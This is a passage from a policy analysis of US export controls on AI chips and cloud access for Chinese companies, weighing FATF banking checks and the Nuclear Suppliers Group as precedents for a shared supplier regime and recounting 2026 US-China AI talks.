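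In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the figure that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. It gives the American limit as 100,000 per company.

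In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that Kress did not explain the halt. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, a rough guess, those sales would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, little more than a tenth of the 750,000 that ten companies could have bought at 75,000 each.

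Before the halt, most of the delay came from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese officials were also deciding case by case which chips to let in. They wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, so that Chinese chipmakers would have the mainland market. BIS's rule made this difficult, because it still presumes refusal of H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

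Sending chips to Hong Kong was one way to satisfy both governments. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the new policy applies there, while Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland. Chinese regulators told companies they could send their chips to the territory, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong lacks the power supply to run them.

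As a result, there is very little evidence about how well Chinese buyers screen their users. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had probably brought several times as many chips into China by the end of 2025. No American condition governs who uses those smuggled chips. Jensen Huang, who has since returned as Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

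### Nationality and conduct

A cloud company can look more closely at customers because of where they come from or what they do, but either approach would miss some dangerous ones.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, would have passed a nationality check. It had trained chemists, plenty of money, and legal status as a religious organisation in a country allied to the United States. Section 744.24 would not have applied to it however many chips it rented, but the rule does require a licence for a Chinese medical company that wants 800 H100s to study cancer scans.

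A conduct check might miss a Chinese naval research institute. Suppose the institute rents 2,000 chips through a commercial subsidiary and tells the cloud company that it is training a language model. It then does so, pays on time and uses exactly what it ordered. The danger is what the navy will do with the model, which the cloud company could not learn from billing records. The company cannot easily look further, because its contracts usually promise privacy. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it impossible for them to see a customer's data.

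Officials use nationality partly because they cannot observe intentions. BIS made this argument for targeting China in 2022. But nationality does not help officials identify most terrorists.

A cloud company could use a customer's origin to decide how many questions to ask and the customer's conduct to decide whether to refuse service. Egan and Heim's proposal came close to this. It would still have treated Chinese customers differently, but most would have kept their access.

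Even a check based purely on conduct would affect Chinese companies more than others if it applied only to very large customers. Few organisations outside the United States want thousands of chips for training, and many of those that do are Chinese. A lower threshold would spread the burden more evenly, but it would also cover many ordinary small businesses.

### Bank checks as a precedent

Egan and Heim borrowed their scheme from banking, where the United States and China already apply a common standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, including rules on checking customers. Members write these into their own laws. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but still expects it to follow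 the standards.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that rival countries can run the same check without giving each other their customers' files. A bank in Shanghai reports suspicious payments to a Chinese agency, and a bank in New York reports them to an American one. The two governments can then ask each other about particular cases.

China has also accepted a common list of suspect countries. The FATF asks its members to take special precautions with a few jurisdictions, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. It makes these decisions by consensus, and a Chinese official was its president when it restored its full measures against Iran in February 2020. Beijing has therefore gone along with banking controls on North Korea and Iran, two of the third states that most concern Washington, under a body that does not treat China as a target.

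The most serious weakness in the comparison is motive. FATF members do not use customer checks to hold back another member's banks, whereas the US government openly wants to slow Chinese AI. Banks also know broadly what to look for, because nearly every country outlaws money laundering and terrorist financing. Governments have no similar agreement about which AI training is dangerous. Finally, a bank can see who paid whom and how much, while a cloud company sees little beyond chip-hours and the type of equipment.

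Banks' customer checks were also slow to work. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers then began splitting their payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and AI developers might similarly split a training project among several cloud companies. Financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be cheap because it would affect so few customers, but a check broad enough to look for terrorists would affect more customers and would not be cheap.

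FATF membership does not guarantee good enforcement either. When the FATF evaluated China in 2019, it gave the country low marks for finding out who really owned companies and for freezing assets under UN sanctions. The United States had received a similarly low mark on company ownership in 2016. China's financial intelligence agency also had not yet joined the Egmont Group, a network through which 166 such agencies exchange information.

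Russia's suspension from the FATF might also worry Beijing, because the reason was the war in Ukraine, not a failure by Russian banks to check their customers. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that China might lose its seat in an AI body during a crisis over Taiwan, after Chinese cloud companies had spent years adopting the body's rules.

### China's own identity rules

China already requires the first step of a cloud check, which is verifying the customer's identity. Its 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law obliges internet companies to do this and to refuse service to anyone who will not cooperate. A 2022 law against telecom and online fraud specifically requires users of cloud services to give their real identity. A customer who wants a server in mainland China from Alibaba or Tencent therefore has to submit an identity document or a business licence.

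So Beijing can hardly object in principle to cloud companies knowing who their customers are. Its own rules on this are stricter than American ones, since they apply to small accounts and to Chinese citizens as well as foreigners. They would be more useful against a small criminal group than section 744.24 is.

They still fall well short of Egan and Heim's scheme, because they establish who opened an account but do not require the provider to count a customer's operations or look for signs of a large training run. They also matter less in the data centres that Chinese companies run abroad, where local law applies. The Chinese police use real-name records to pursue dissidents as well as fraudsters, so an American cloud company would have good reason to be cautious if Beijing told it that a customer was dangerous.

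### Shell companies and rival governments

Any of these checks can fail if the customer hides behind a shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that an American rule due in January 2024 would help by requiring companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. China, by contrast, has required most companies to report their beneficial owners since November 2024. American officials investigating a shell company in Delaware may now have less ownership information to consult than Chinese officials investigating one in Shenzhen.

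Cloud companies could compare records to catch customers who split their orders between providers, but American competition law may limit what rivals can share. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest. It might also help governments that want a shared list of barred users.

The harder objection for Beijing is that the records would go to a rival government. Under the American proposals, cloud companies would report to the Commerce Department, which also decides which Chinese companies may buy chips. If a Chinese developer rented computing power from Amazon, the department could learn who owned the developer, how much computing power it used and roughly what for.

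The H200 rule already requires something similar. Because China is one of the eight places on BIS's list, a Chinese cloud company would have to disclose nearly every customer it expected to use the chips, including domestic firms with no military connection. Microsoft would probably refuse to give Beijing such a list. BIS could remove China and Macau from its list and keep the other six places. Chinese buyers would then report their Russian, Iranian and North Korean users, and the bans on military and weapons work would still apply to everyone. But Washington would have no list of Chinese users to compare with its own intelligence, and would have to rely on assurances from companies such as Alibaba that none of those users worked for the Chinese military.

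## Why did Moscow sit in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and does the reason apply to China and AI?

The United States has shared a supplier regime with its main rival before. In 1975 the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose participants agree on conditions for selling reactors, uranium and related equipment. Washington was then using a separate Western embargo to stop Moscow from buying a nuclear reactor. If Moscow could cooperate despite the embargo, perhaps Beijing could work with Washington against dangerous users of AI while the chip controls stay in place. That depends on why Moscow joined and how much the embargo harmed it.

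### From India's test to a group of suppliers

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

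The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already required safeguards on nuclear exports, and a committee of exporters had drawn up a list of the goods that needed them. But the list left out know-how, and France, an important exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. Other countries might ignore the list if French companies could win orders by selling without safeguards.

Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting of the main nuclear exporters over a large public conference. In August 1974 he told his staff that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries ought to do some of the work. On 17 October the State Department sent its Moscow embassy a telegram about the plan. American officials had assumed from the start that the Soviet Union should take part, but they were unsure how Soviet leaders would feel about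 theirs being the only communist state among US allies. They thought a promise to admit Soviet allies later would help. By 21 December Moscow had agreed to attend.

France was harder to persuade. Its officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear powers and being outvoted in it, and West Germany would not take part without France. In April 1975 Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, not affect contracts already signed, and keep its meetings confidential. The consensus rule also protected the Soviet Union, which the United States and its five allies could otherwise have outvoted six to one.

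The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan met in London on 25 April 1975. By November they had agreed on guidelines for nuclear exports. Sellers would require IAEA safeguards on listed goods, physical protection against theft, and the buyer's assurance that it would not make nuclear explosives. They would also show restraint in exporting plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, since both can produce material for bombs. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976 along with several Western countries, and the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978.

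By then the group had stopped meeting. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to trace the breakdown mainly to France. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted sellers to require safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, including those it had built itself, and France would not agree. The Soviet Union was among the countries that wanted to keep meeting. The full group did not meet again until March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1992 it adopted the condition that France had resisted, along with a second list for dual-use goods.

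### How the group works

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 "participating governments", which it does not call "members" because it is not based on a treaty. They adopt the guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own laws, so each government decides its own licences. The group says that it neither limits supply nor takes collective decisions on particular sales (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic*, 2026). It also does not check whether participants follow the guidelines (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025).

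Part 1 of the guidelines covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. An official considering a dual-use sale asks whether the item suits the declared purpose, whether the buyer has a history of secret purchasing, and whether its country has effective export controls. Since 2004 the guidelines have also had a "catch-all" provision, which lets a government control the export of goods on neither list if it suspects they are meant for a weapons programme.

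The main protection against a persistent buyer is the refusal notice. Suppose a trading company orders vacuum pumps from a Japanese manufacturer, and Tokyo refuses the licence because it suspects a weapons programme. Tokyo then notifies the other participants. If the company places the same order in Germany, German officials are supposed to consult Tokyo before they approve it, but they don't need Tokyo's consent.

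These controls affect little ordinary trade. Almost all the refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards. According to Reitmann, export controls of every kind applied to about 2% of the European Union's exports in 2022, and governments refused 0.04%.

### Why Moscow joined

The Soviet Union had already learned from its experience with China what could happen when a nuclear supplier was careless. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes how Moscow began helping China with nuclear technology in 1955, declined to hand over weapon designs in 1959 and cancelled the cooperation in 1961. China tested a bomb three years later. NTI, a Washington nuclear security non-profit, compares this lesson to the one Americans drew from India.

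Both superpowers also worried that their own allies might build nuclear weapons. Moscow watched East Germany, Cuba and North Korea, while Washington watched West Germany, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Each benefited when the other restrained its allies.

The group asked little of Moscow in return. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, quotes U.S. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll as finding "no export areas" in which Soviet policy was looser than American policy. The Soviet Union was also not yet a major nuclear exporter, so it gave up few sales.

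Most importantly, the guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Stewart reports that Britain wanted to make sure they didn't affect its own status as a nuclear power, and he thinks the other nuclear powers probably set the same condition. As a seller, the Soviet Union accepted limits. As a buyer it accepted none, and the guidelines did not touch its weapons. (The Part 1 guidelines now cover sales to participants too.)

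A seat in the group also gave Moscow information. In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, warned that enlarging the group would give Moscow direct access to Western suppliers' dealings with their customers.

Moscow's behaviour suggests that it wanted the rules to work. NTI reports that it regularly sided with the countries that favoured strict controls, although *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (NonproArchive, 2023) describes a 1976 British record in which Soviet delegates doubted that some American proposals were practical. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, at some risk of exposing a spy. Western pressure stopped the test preparations, though South Africa went on to build six bombs. Later, after Soviet heavy water turned up in the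 Indian and Pakistani programmes, Moscow cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting it in amounts just below the controls' 1,000-kilogram threshold.

Much of this cooperation happened outside the NSG, which did not hold a full meeting for more than 13 years. Potter (2009) recalls that Soviet and American ambassadors also held talks on nonproliferation every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. Hibbs cites a participant who recalled that the two sides had agreed to leave their political quarrels outside the group, though the long gap between full meetings must have made that easier.

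### CoCom and the Kaliningrad reactor

While the Soviet Union was helping to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it was also the main target of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which consisted of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. CoCom kept lists of goods that its members would not sell to communist countries. Exceptions needed unanimous approval, so any member could veto another's sale. Six of the seven governments that met in London belonged to CoCom.

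Nuclear reactors were on CoCom's list. In 1974 a West German company wanted to sell the Soviet Union a 1,300-megawatt reactor, worth $540 million, for a site at Kaliningrad. Moscow would pay by sending electricity to West Berlin and West Germany. According to *Options Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*, an American document from early 1975 published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the United States and Britain were withholding their consent. Washington would agree only if the reactor came under IAEA safeguards. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised this condition with Soviet leaders in October 1974, the same month as the State Department's telegram about the suppliers' group. They refused because they saw no point in inspecting a country that already had the bomb, and the NPT did not require it.

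The American veto was still in place when the seven governments met in London the following April. After mid-May, Kissinger told President Ford in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that every other CoCom member was ready to approve the sale.

The American options paper argued that the US government had confused two purposes. CoCom existed to protect Western strategic interests, while safeguards existed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The strategic worry about this sale was that Soviet engineers might learn things useful for naval reactors, and inspectors counting uranium would not prevent that. The paper said it might be "untenable logically and politically" to push safeguards through CoCom when no strategic question was involved. It also judged that the Soviet Union already had more than enough fissile material and was very unlikely to divert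 any from the reactor.

Ford agreed to lift the veto if the Soviet Union supplied the uranium and promised to use the reactor peacefully. The decision, which Kissinger set out in *National Security Decision Memorandum 298*, also meant that Washington would demand safeguards on future CoCom sales to nuclear powers only if there was a significant risk of diversion.

CoCom handled another nuclear case besides the reactor. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* records a 1974 decision to keep insisting in CoCom that the Soviet Union return depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. Officials knew that CoCom and the suppliers' talks were connected. The US arms control agency wanted the reactor decision to fit American aims at the suppliers' conference, and the Office of the Historian's notes link the September 1975 instructions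 for London to both CoCom decisions. But officials kept the two sets of talks separate, and according to the options paper, the reactor was likely to make little difference to overall relations with Moscow.

CoCom and the suppliers' group also covered different goods. CoCom restricted many dual-use items, such as computers, whereas the NSG of the 1970s dealt only with goods made for nuclear use. Pakistan took advantage of this gap by buying inverters, which regulate electric current and have many ordinary industrial uses, to run centrifuges for enriching uranium. Stewart found that Britain suspected this as early as 1976. By 1978, when no suppliers' group was meeting, Britain was approaching other manufacturing countries one at a time. It left out the Soviet Union, partly because British officials feared that Pakistan might move closer to Moscow and that the Russians would be tempted to exploit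 the affair.

So Western governments were willing to agree with Moscow on a list of reactors and centrifuge plants, but were reluctant to involve it in a live case about ordinary industrial goods. The NSG finished its dual-use list only in 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. At the time, CoCom, which disbanded in 1994, was removing nuclear-related items from its own list.

### Russia's seat since the Cold War

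Potter had warned that Soviet exports might become less prudent if economic motives outweighed nonproliferation. In the 1990s Russia, short of money, agreed to sell reactors to India, which had not accepted safeguards on all of its nuclear sites. Russia claimed that a 1988 agreement exempted the sale from the 1992 rule. When Washington asked for evidence of a commercial contract, Russia supplied none and went ahead. In 2001 it sent fuel to another Indian plant, citing an exception for reactor safety. Hibbs reports that nearly every other participant thought this broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended the supply in 2004.

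When Russia used the same exception again in 2006, few objected, because the United States was negotiating its own nuclear agreement with India. In 2008 Washington pressed the group into exempting India from the rule altogether. China, which had joined in 2004, then used an argument like Russia's to justify selling more reactors to Pakistan. All three powers bent the guidelines for a customer or partner, and the group could not stop them.

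Russia has kept its seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia over the war, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group acts by consensus and can hardly expel a participant that objects. The participants can still agree on a text. In April 2026 they submitted a revised account of their work to the IAEA, their first since July 2022. But Reitmann writes that they have shared less information as tensions have risen, because governments don't want to give sensitive material to competitors. This damages the refusal notices in particular. If Japan stopped telling the others which buyers it had refused, a determined buyer could try the next country.

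The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor for conventional arms and dual-use goods, is in a worse position. Its founders let Russia in for political reasons. In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis recalls that Wassenaar was part of a wider effort to engage Russia and the former Soviet bloc while NATO was expanding. Washington made membership attractive by offering benefits in other areas, and Lewis suggests a parallel with space cooperation, which brought Russia income. The arrangement began with 33 members and now has 42.

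Russia is a member of Wassenaar, but since 2022 it has also been a target of other members' export controls, including restrictions on chip sales that they drew up outside the arrangement. Russia can block any new entry on Wassenaar's list, because changes need unanimous agreement. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written soon after the first American AI chip controls, described Russia as unlikely to join a new consensus with the West. The old lists remain in force, but members that want new controls work around Russia. In 2024 the United States, Britain and several other members adopted similar controls on quantum computers through their own laws.

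The NSG has been easier to preserve than Wassenaar because its participants still share a basic aim. Russia doesn't want more countries to have nuclear weapons, and it can make most of the equipment on the NSG's list itself. Wassenaar covers dual-use goods that Russia needs for its war.

### The Soviet Union in 1975 and China now

| | Soviet Union, 1975 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of the technology | Thousands of nuclear weapons and its own fuel cycle | AI models a few months behind the frontier |
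| Dependence on the other side's supply | None for weapons; some interest in Western reactor engineering | Heavy: Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia |
| Western refusal to sell the same goods | Yes, through CoCom, but Moscow could do without them | Yes, and Chinese developers badly want them |
| Military and civilian overlap | Real, but inspectors can account for nuclear material | The same chips serve both, and sellers can rarely see what they are used for |
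| Agreement on who is dangerous | Broad, and it included each side's own allies | Terrorists and criminals, probably North Korea, but not Russia |

The best argument for applying the precedent to China is that the Soviet Union helped control nuclear exports even while Washington was using CoCom to veto a reactor that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had told Schmidt he considered important. Moscow helped because new nuclear powers would have threatened it whether or not it got the reactor. China has comparable reasons to fear AI-assisted attacks on its banks or an engineered disease, and chip controls don't reduce those dangers. It has also stayed in the NSG through four years of American chip controls, so it already cooperates with Washington on nuclear exports while Washington restricts its access to chips.

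The trouble with this argument is that the Soviet Union could easily do without what CoCom refused it. Kissinger told Ford that the technology in the West German reactor was unclassified and dated from before 1968. China, by contrast, is so short of AI chips that the shortage sustains large-scale smuggling. Nuclear weapons also keep their value for decades without foreign parts, whereas an AI company that stops getting new chips soon falls behind its rivals.

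American officials made a similar distinction in 1975. They were willing to drop safeguards for the Soviet Union because it had enough fissile material not to be tempted to divert any. Kissinger's memorandum treats China as a special case because it was a nuclear power without much capacity to produce plutonium, so imports could matter more. In AI chips, China today resembles the China of that memorandum more than it resembles the Soviet Union.

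China's standing also differs from the Soviet Union's. The NPT, which Washington and Moscow had drafted together, recognised the Soviet Union as a nuclear power, and the supplier guidelines did nothing to reduce its arsenal. No treaty gives China a comparable place in AI, and BIS cites preserving a US lead as one reason for its chip rules. Lewis argues that a new export regime has to start from a problem its members share, and that even European allies don't see preserving American technological dominance as one. Beijing is unlikely to see it as one either.

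Washington has also abandoned the separation that officials insisted on in 1975. CoCom and the NSG had different lists and purposes, and nobody asked the Soviet Union to enforce CoCom. Today the same American bureau controls chips bound for Iran and for China, often under the same provisions. If China helped keep H100s out of Iran, it would be enforcing part of a system that also keeps them out of China. Separate lists would be harder to maintain for chips than for reactors, because a terrorist group might want the same chips as Alibaba.

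Washington and Beijing also agree less about whom to refuse than Washington and Moscow did. In 1975 Moscow was prepared to keep nuclear weapons from East Germany and North Korea, so a patron can restrain its friends if their weapons would endanger it too. China has less reason to fear Russian AI. Beijing would lose a good deal by refusing chips to Moscow, and it is hard to see how refusing would make China safer.

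Finally, Moscow was worth inviting because it could have undercut the other suppliers. China can't yet do that in advanced chips, except for a few small buyers. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Because those few suppliers are mostly in the United States and allied countries, Washington can restrict chips without Beijing's agreement.

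Moscow's reason for joining the NSG applies fairly well to China as a maker of open-weight models. Chinese companies release most of the leading ones, and American law can't stop them. This puts China much closer to the Soviet Union's position in 1975, because it has the technology, it can supply others, and attackers could turn what it supplies against it. But China would have to change more than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union was already as strict as the United States about nuclear exports, so joining hardly changed its behaviour. Beijing would have to stop companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which compete by giving their models away, from releasing the most dangerous ones.

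## Would Beijing join a regime whose tools are used against it?

China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for 22 years. Since 2021 it has campaigned at the United Nations against the restrictions that such groups place on developing countries. In 2026 it began AI talks with Washington and drafted export controls on its own AI technology. Nobody has yet invited China to join a supplier regime for AI chips or models, so any forecast of whether it would join has to rely on its actions in these other cases.

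### China's record with supplier regimes

When seven governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, China had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it dismissed as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. It joined the treaty in 1992, applied to the group in January 2004, and became a member that May. Earlier that month, it had signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma. The group's rules would have forbidden a new sale to Pakistan but allowed existing contracts to go ahead.

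Beijing's seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also let it keep India out. The group admits members by consensus, and since 2016 China has withheld its consent on the ground that India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China also applied in 2004 to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict sales of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It had promised in the 1990s to follow the regime's guidelines. The United States and other members doubted that Beijing controlled the Chinese companies selling missile parts to Pakistan and Iran, and they have never admitted China.

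In November 2000, China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In return, Washington waived sanctions for past sales and said it would resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Less than a year later, Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan. The episode suggests that Beijing will accept limits on its exports in exchange for technology, but that Washington may not be able to rely on those limits.

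Beijing accepts export controls more readily than it accepts the groups that have excluded it. China belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Australia Group. It was not among Wassenaar's founders, and Wassenaar's predecessor, CoCom, had restricted sales to China. China has long complained that the Australia Group's members restrict chemical sales to other signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but in 2002 it issued its own control lists for chemicals and biological materials, which overlap heavily with the group's.

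### The complaint about discrimination

In December 2021 China took this complaint to the UN General Assembly with a resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses. The resolution affirmed every state's right to trade in equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes, expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and urged governments to drop any that conflicted with their treaty obligations. The Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, arguing that export controls do not stop peaceful trade and that the resolution would weaken the existing regimes.

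Only about 40% of the UN's 193 members voted in favour, so the resolution did not show that developing countries as a whole agreed with Beijing. China still brought the subject back to the Assembly in 2022 and 2024.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, applies the same complaint to AI. It opposes both "forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development and using unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It also calls on governments to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.

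These positions are compatible with some kinds of regime. The 2021 resolution says that its demands do not affect states' nonproliferation obligations, and Beijing could support a ban on selling to listed terrorist groups without contradicting the resolution. Beijing would find it much harder to defend a list of forbidden countries drawn up by a few rich exporters, particularly if China were on it.

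### May: two accounts of one summit

The Trump administration raised the subject of non-state actors during President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to attack the financial system.

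Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Bessent said the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safeguards and then take them to the rest of the world.

The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement was much less detailed. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the ministry reported a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to open an intergovernmental dialogue, but did not describe the dialogue's scope. The two governments had last held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. Bessent expected the new talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months.

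### September: an alert system, but no chips

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

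Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained a single sentence about AI and did not mention the alert proposal. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The forum may matter because trade negotiators expect to exchange concessions. Beijing could bring up chips in a later round even though Greer kept them out of this one.

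Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. This time, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two agreements. The accounts differed mainly on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", while Xinhua continued to call it AI.

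Neither announcement mentioned non-state actors. The incident channel is also a much smaller commitment than a supplier regime, because it does not oblige either government to refuse anyone a chip or a model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

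Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, sees the proposal's modesty as an advantage. "It doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust," he told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. It requires them only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities.

The Trump administration was also wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A supplier regime need not be what Kratsios probably meant by global governance, since its members can still decide their own licences, as they do in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But it would involve common rules, and in 2026 Washington has shown little more interest in those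 than Beijing has.

### November: a new rule three days before a summit

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

Beijing reacted the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against understandings between the two sides, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries treated the rule as an attack on Chinese companies despite its neutral drafting.

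The rule took effect on 19 November, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major operations, so its scope is uncertain.

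Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That principle would cover military decisions, but Xinhua did not report a specific commitment about them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders did not settle their dispute over chips.

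| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI, with no stated agenda |
| New York, 20 September | Proposed incident alerts; chip controls excluded | AI talks under the trade mechanism; no mention of alerts |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | The same |
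| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Coordination on AI safety; AI under human control |

By September, both governments' headline results no longer included the aim Bessent announced in May, and neither government appears to have published the protocol he described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

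Between the September and November summits, Beijing proposed export controls of its own. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of restricted technologies. It adds 40 entries, 23 of them on AI and the rest on solar power and biomedicine. Fourteen would be banned from export, and the other 26 would need official approval.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists several of the prohibited items:

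- the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data
- AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work
- design technology for AI chips with stacked or closely packed components

The restricted list covers models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. In the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size.

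The draft has large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The controls are not yet final, but The Brussels Times' *China to heavily restrict AI export* (2026) reports that companies have had to declare exports of the listed technologies since the draft appeared.

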